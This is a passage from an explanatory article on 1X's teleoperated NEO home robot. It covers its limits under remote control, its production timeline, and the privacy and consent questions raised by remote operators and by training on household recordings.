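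SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the owner also has to approve each session with the expert by voice or phone. This protects the household from unexpected sessions, but an appointment is little help to someone who tires halfway along the shelf, because the robot would still have to hold the duster or put it down until the expert was available.

The robot can still be slow and clumsy under remote control. In an early press demonstration that SMARTmania describes, a person steered NEO throughout, but the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and almost fell while closing the dishwasher. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.

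It is still unclear how much of the work the experts will do. The Jerusalem Post reports that Børnich expects remote operators to do most of it at first. 1X began production at a Californian factory in April 2026, and employees had priority for the first robots. SMARTmania expected some American customers to receive theirs by the end of the year, and customers in other countries from 2027. In January 2026, 1X also presented a model meant to reduce the need for experts by generating a short video of the task and turning it into movements. It needed 12 seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement, and still had trouble with pouring.

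### Privacy and consent with a remote operator

The expert sees through NEO's cameras and hears through its microphones, as BGR points out. 1X promises that the lights on the robot's ears change colour while an expert is connected, that the software can blur people in the picture, and that the owner can mark rooms as off limits. Reports differ on what the off-limits setting does. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, it keeps the robot out of a room only when it is under remote control, while SMARTmania reports that the robot never enters the room, so it can't clean it by itself either. A user who wants her bathroom cleaned but not watched could use the setting only if the Ynetnews account is right.

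Blurring a face also leaves the rest of the home visible, including the letters and medicines on a shelf that needs dusting. Børnich acknowledges that some risk of a security breach remains. An intruder who gained access to a robot with arms might be able to move things in the home as well as see them.

Letting an expert operate the robot for one chore is a separate decision from letting the company train its software on the recordings. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's promise that it does not sell this data or use it to profile the owner, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. But Børnich also describes privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data the owner shares. A disabled user who depends on the robot may feel unable to refuse. To keep her choice free, the company would have to give her the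 same expert help whether or not she shares the recordings.

People who consent to being recorded can't be sure who will see the pictures. In 2020, development versions of a Roomba robot vacuum photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to the data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the images, and some shared pictures, including one of a woman on the toilet, in private social media groups. The manufacturer and the labelling company both called the sharing a breach of contract.

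The owner also can't consent for everyone else in the house. A carer or a visiting sister may not know what it means when the ear lights change colour, and neither controls the app. The owner would need to tell them before the session starts, and reschedule it if they object.
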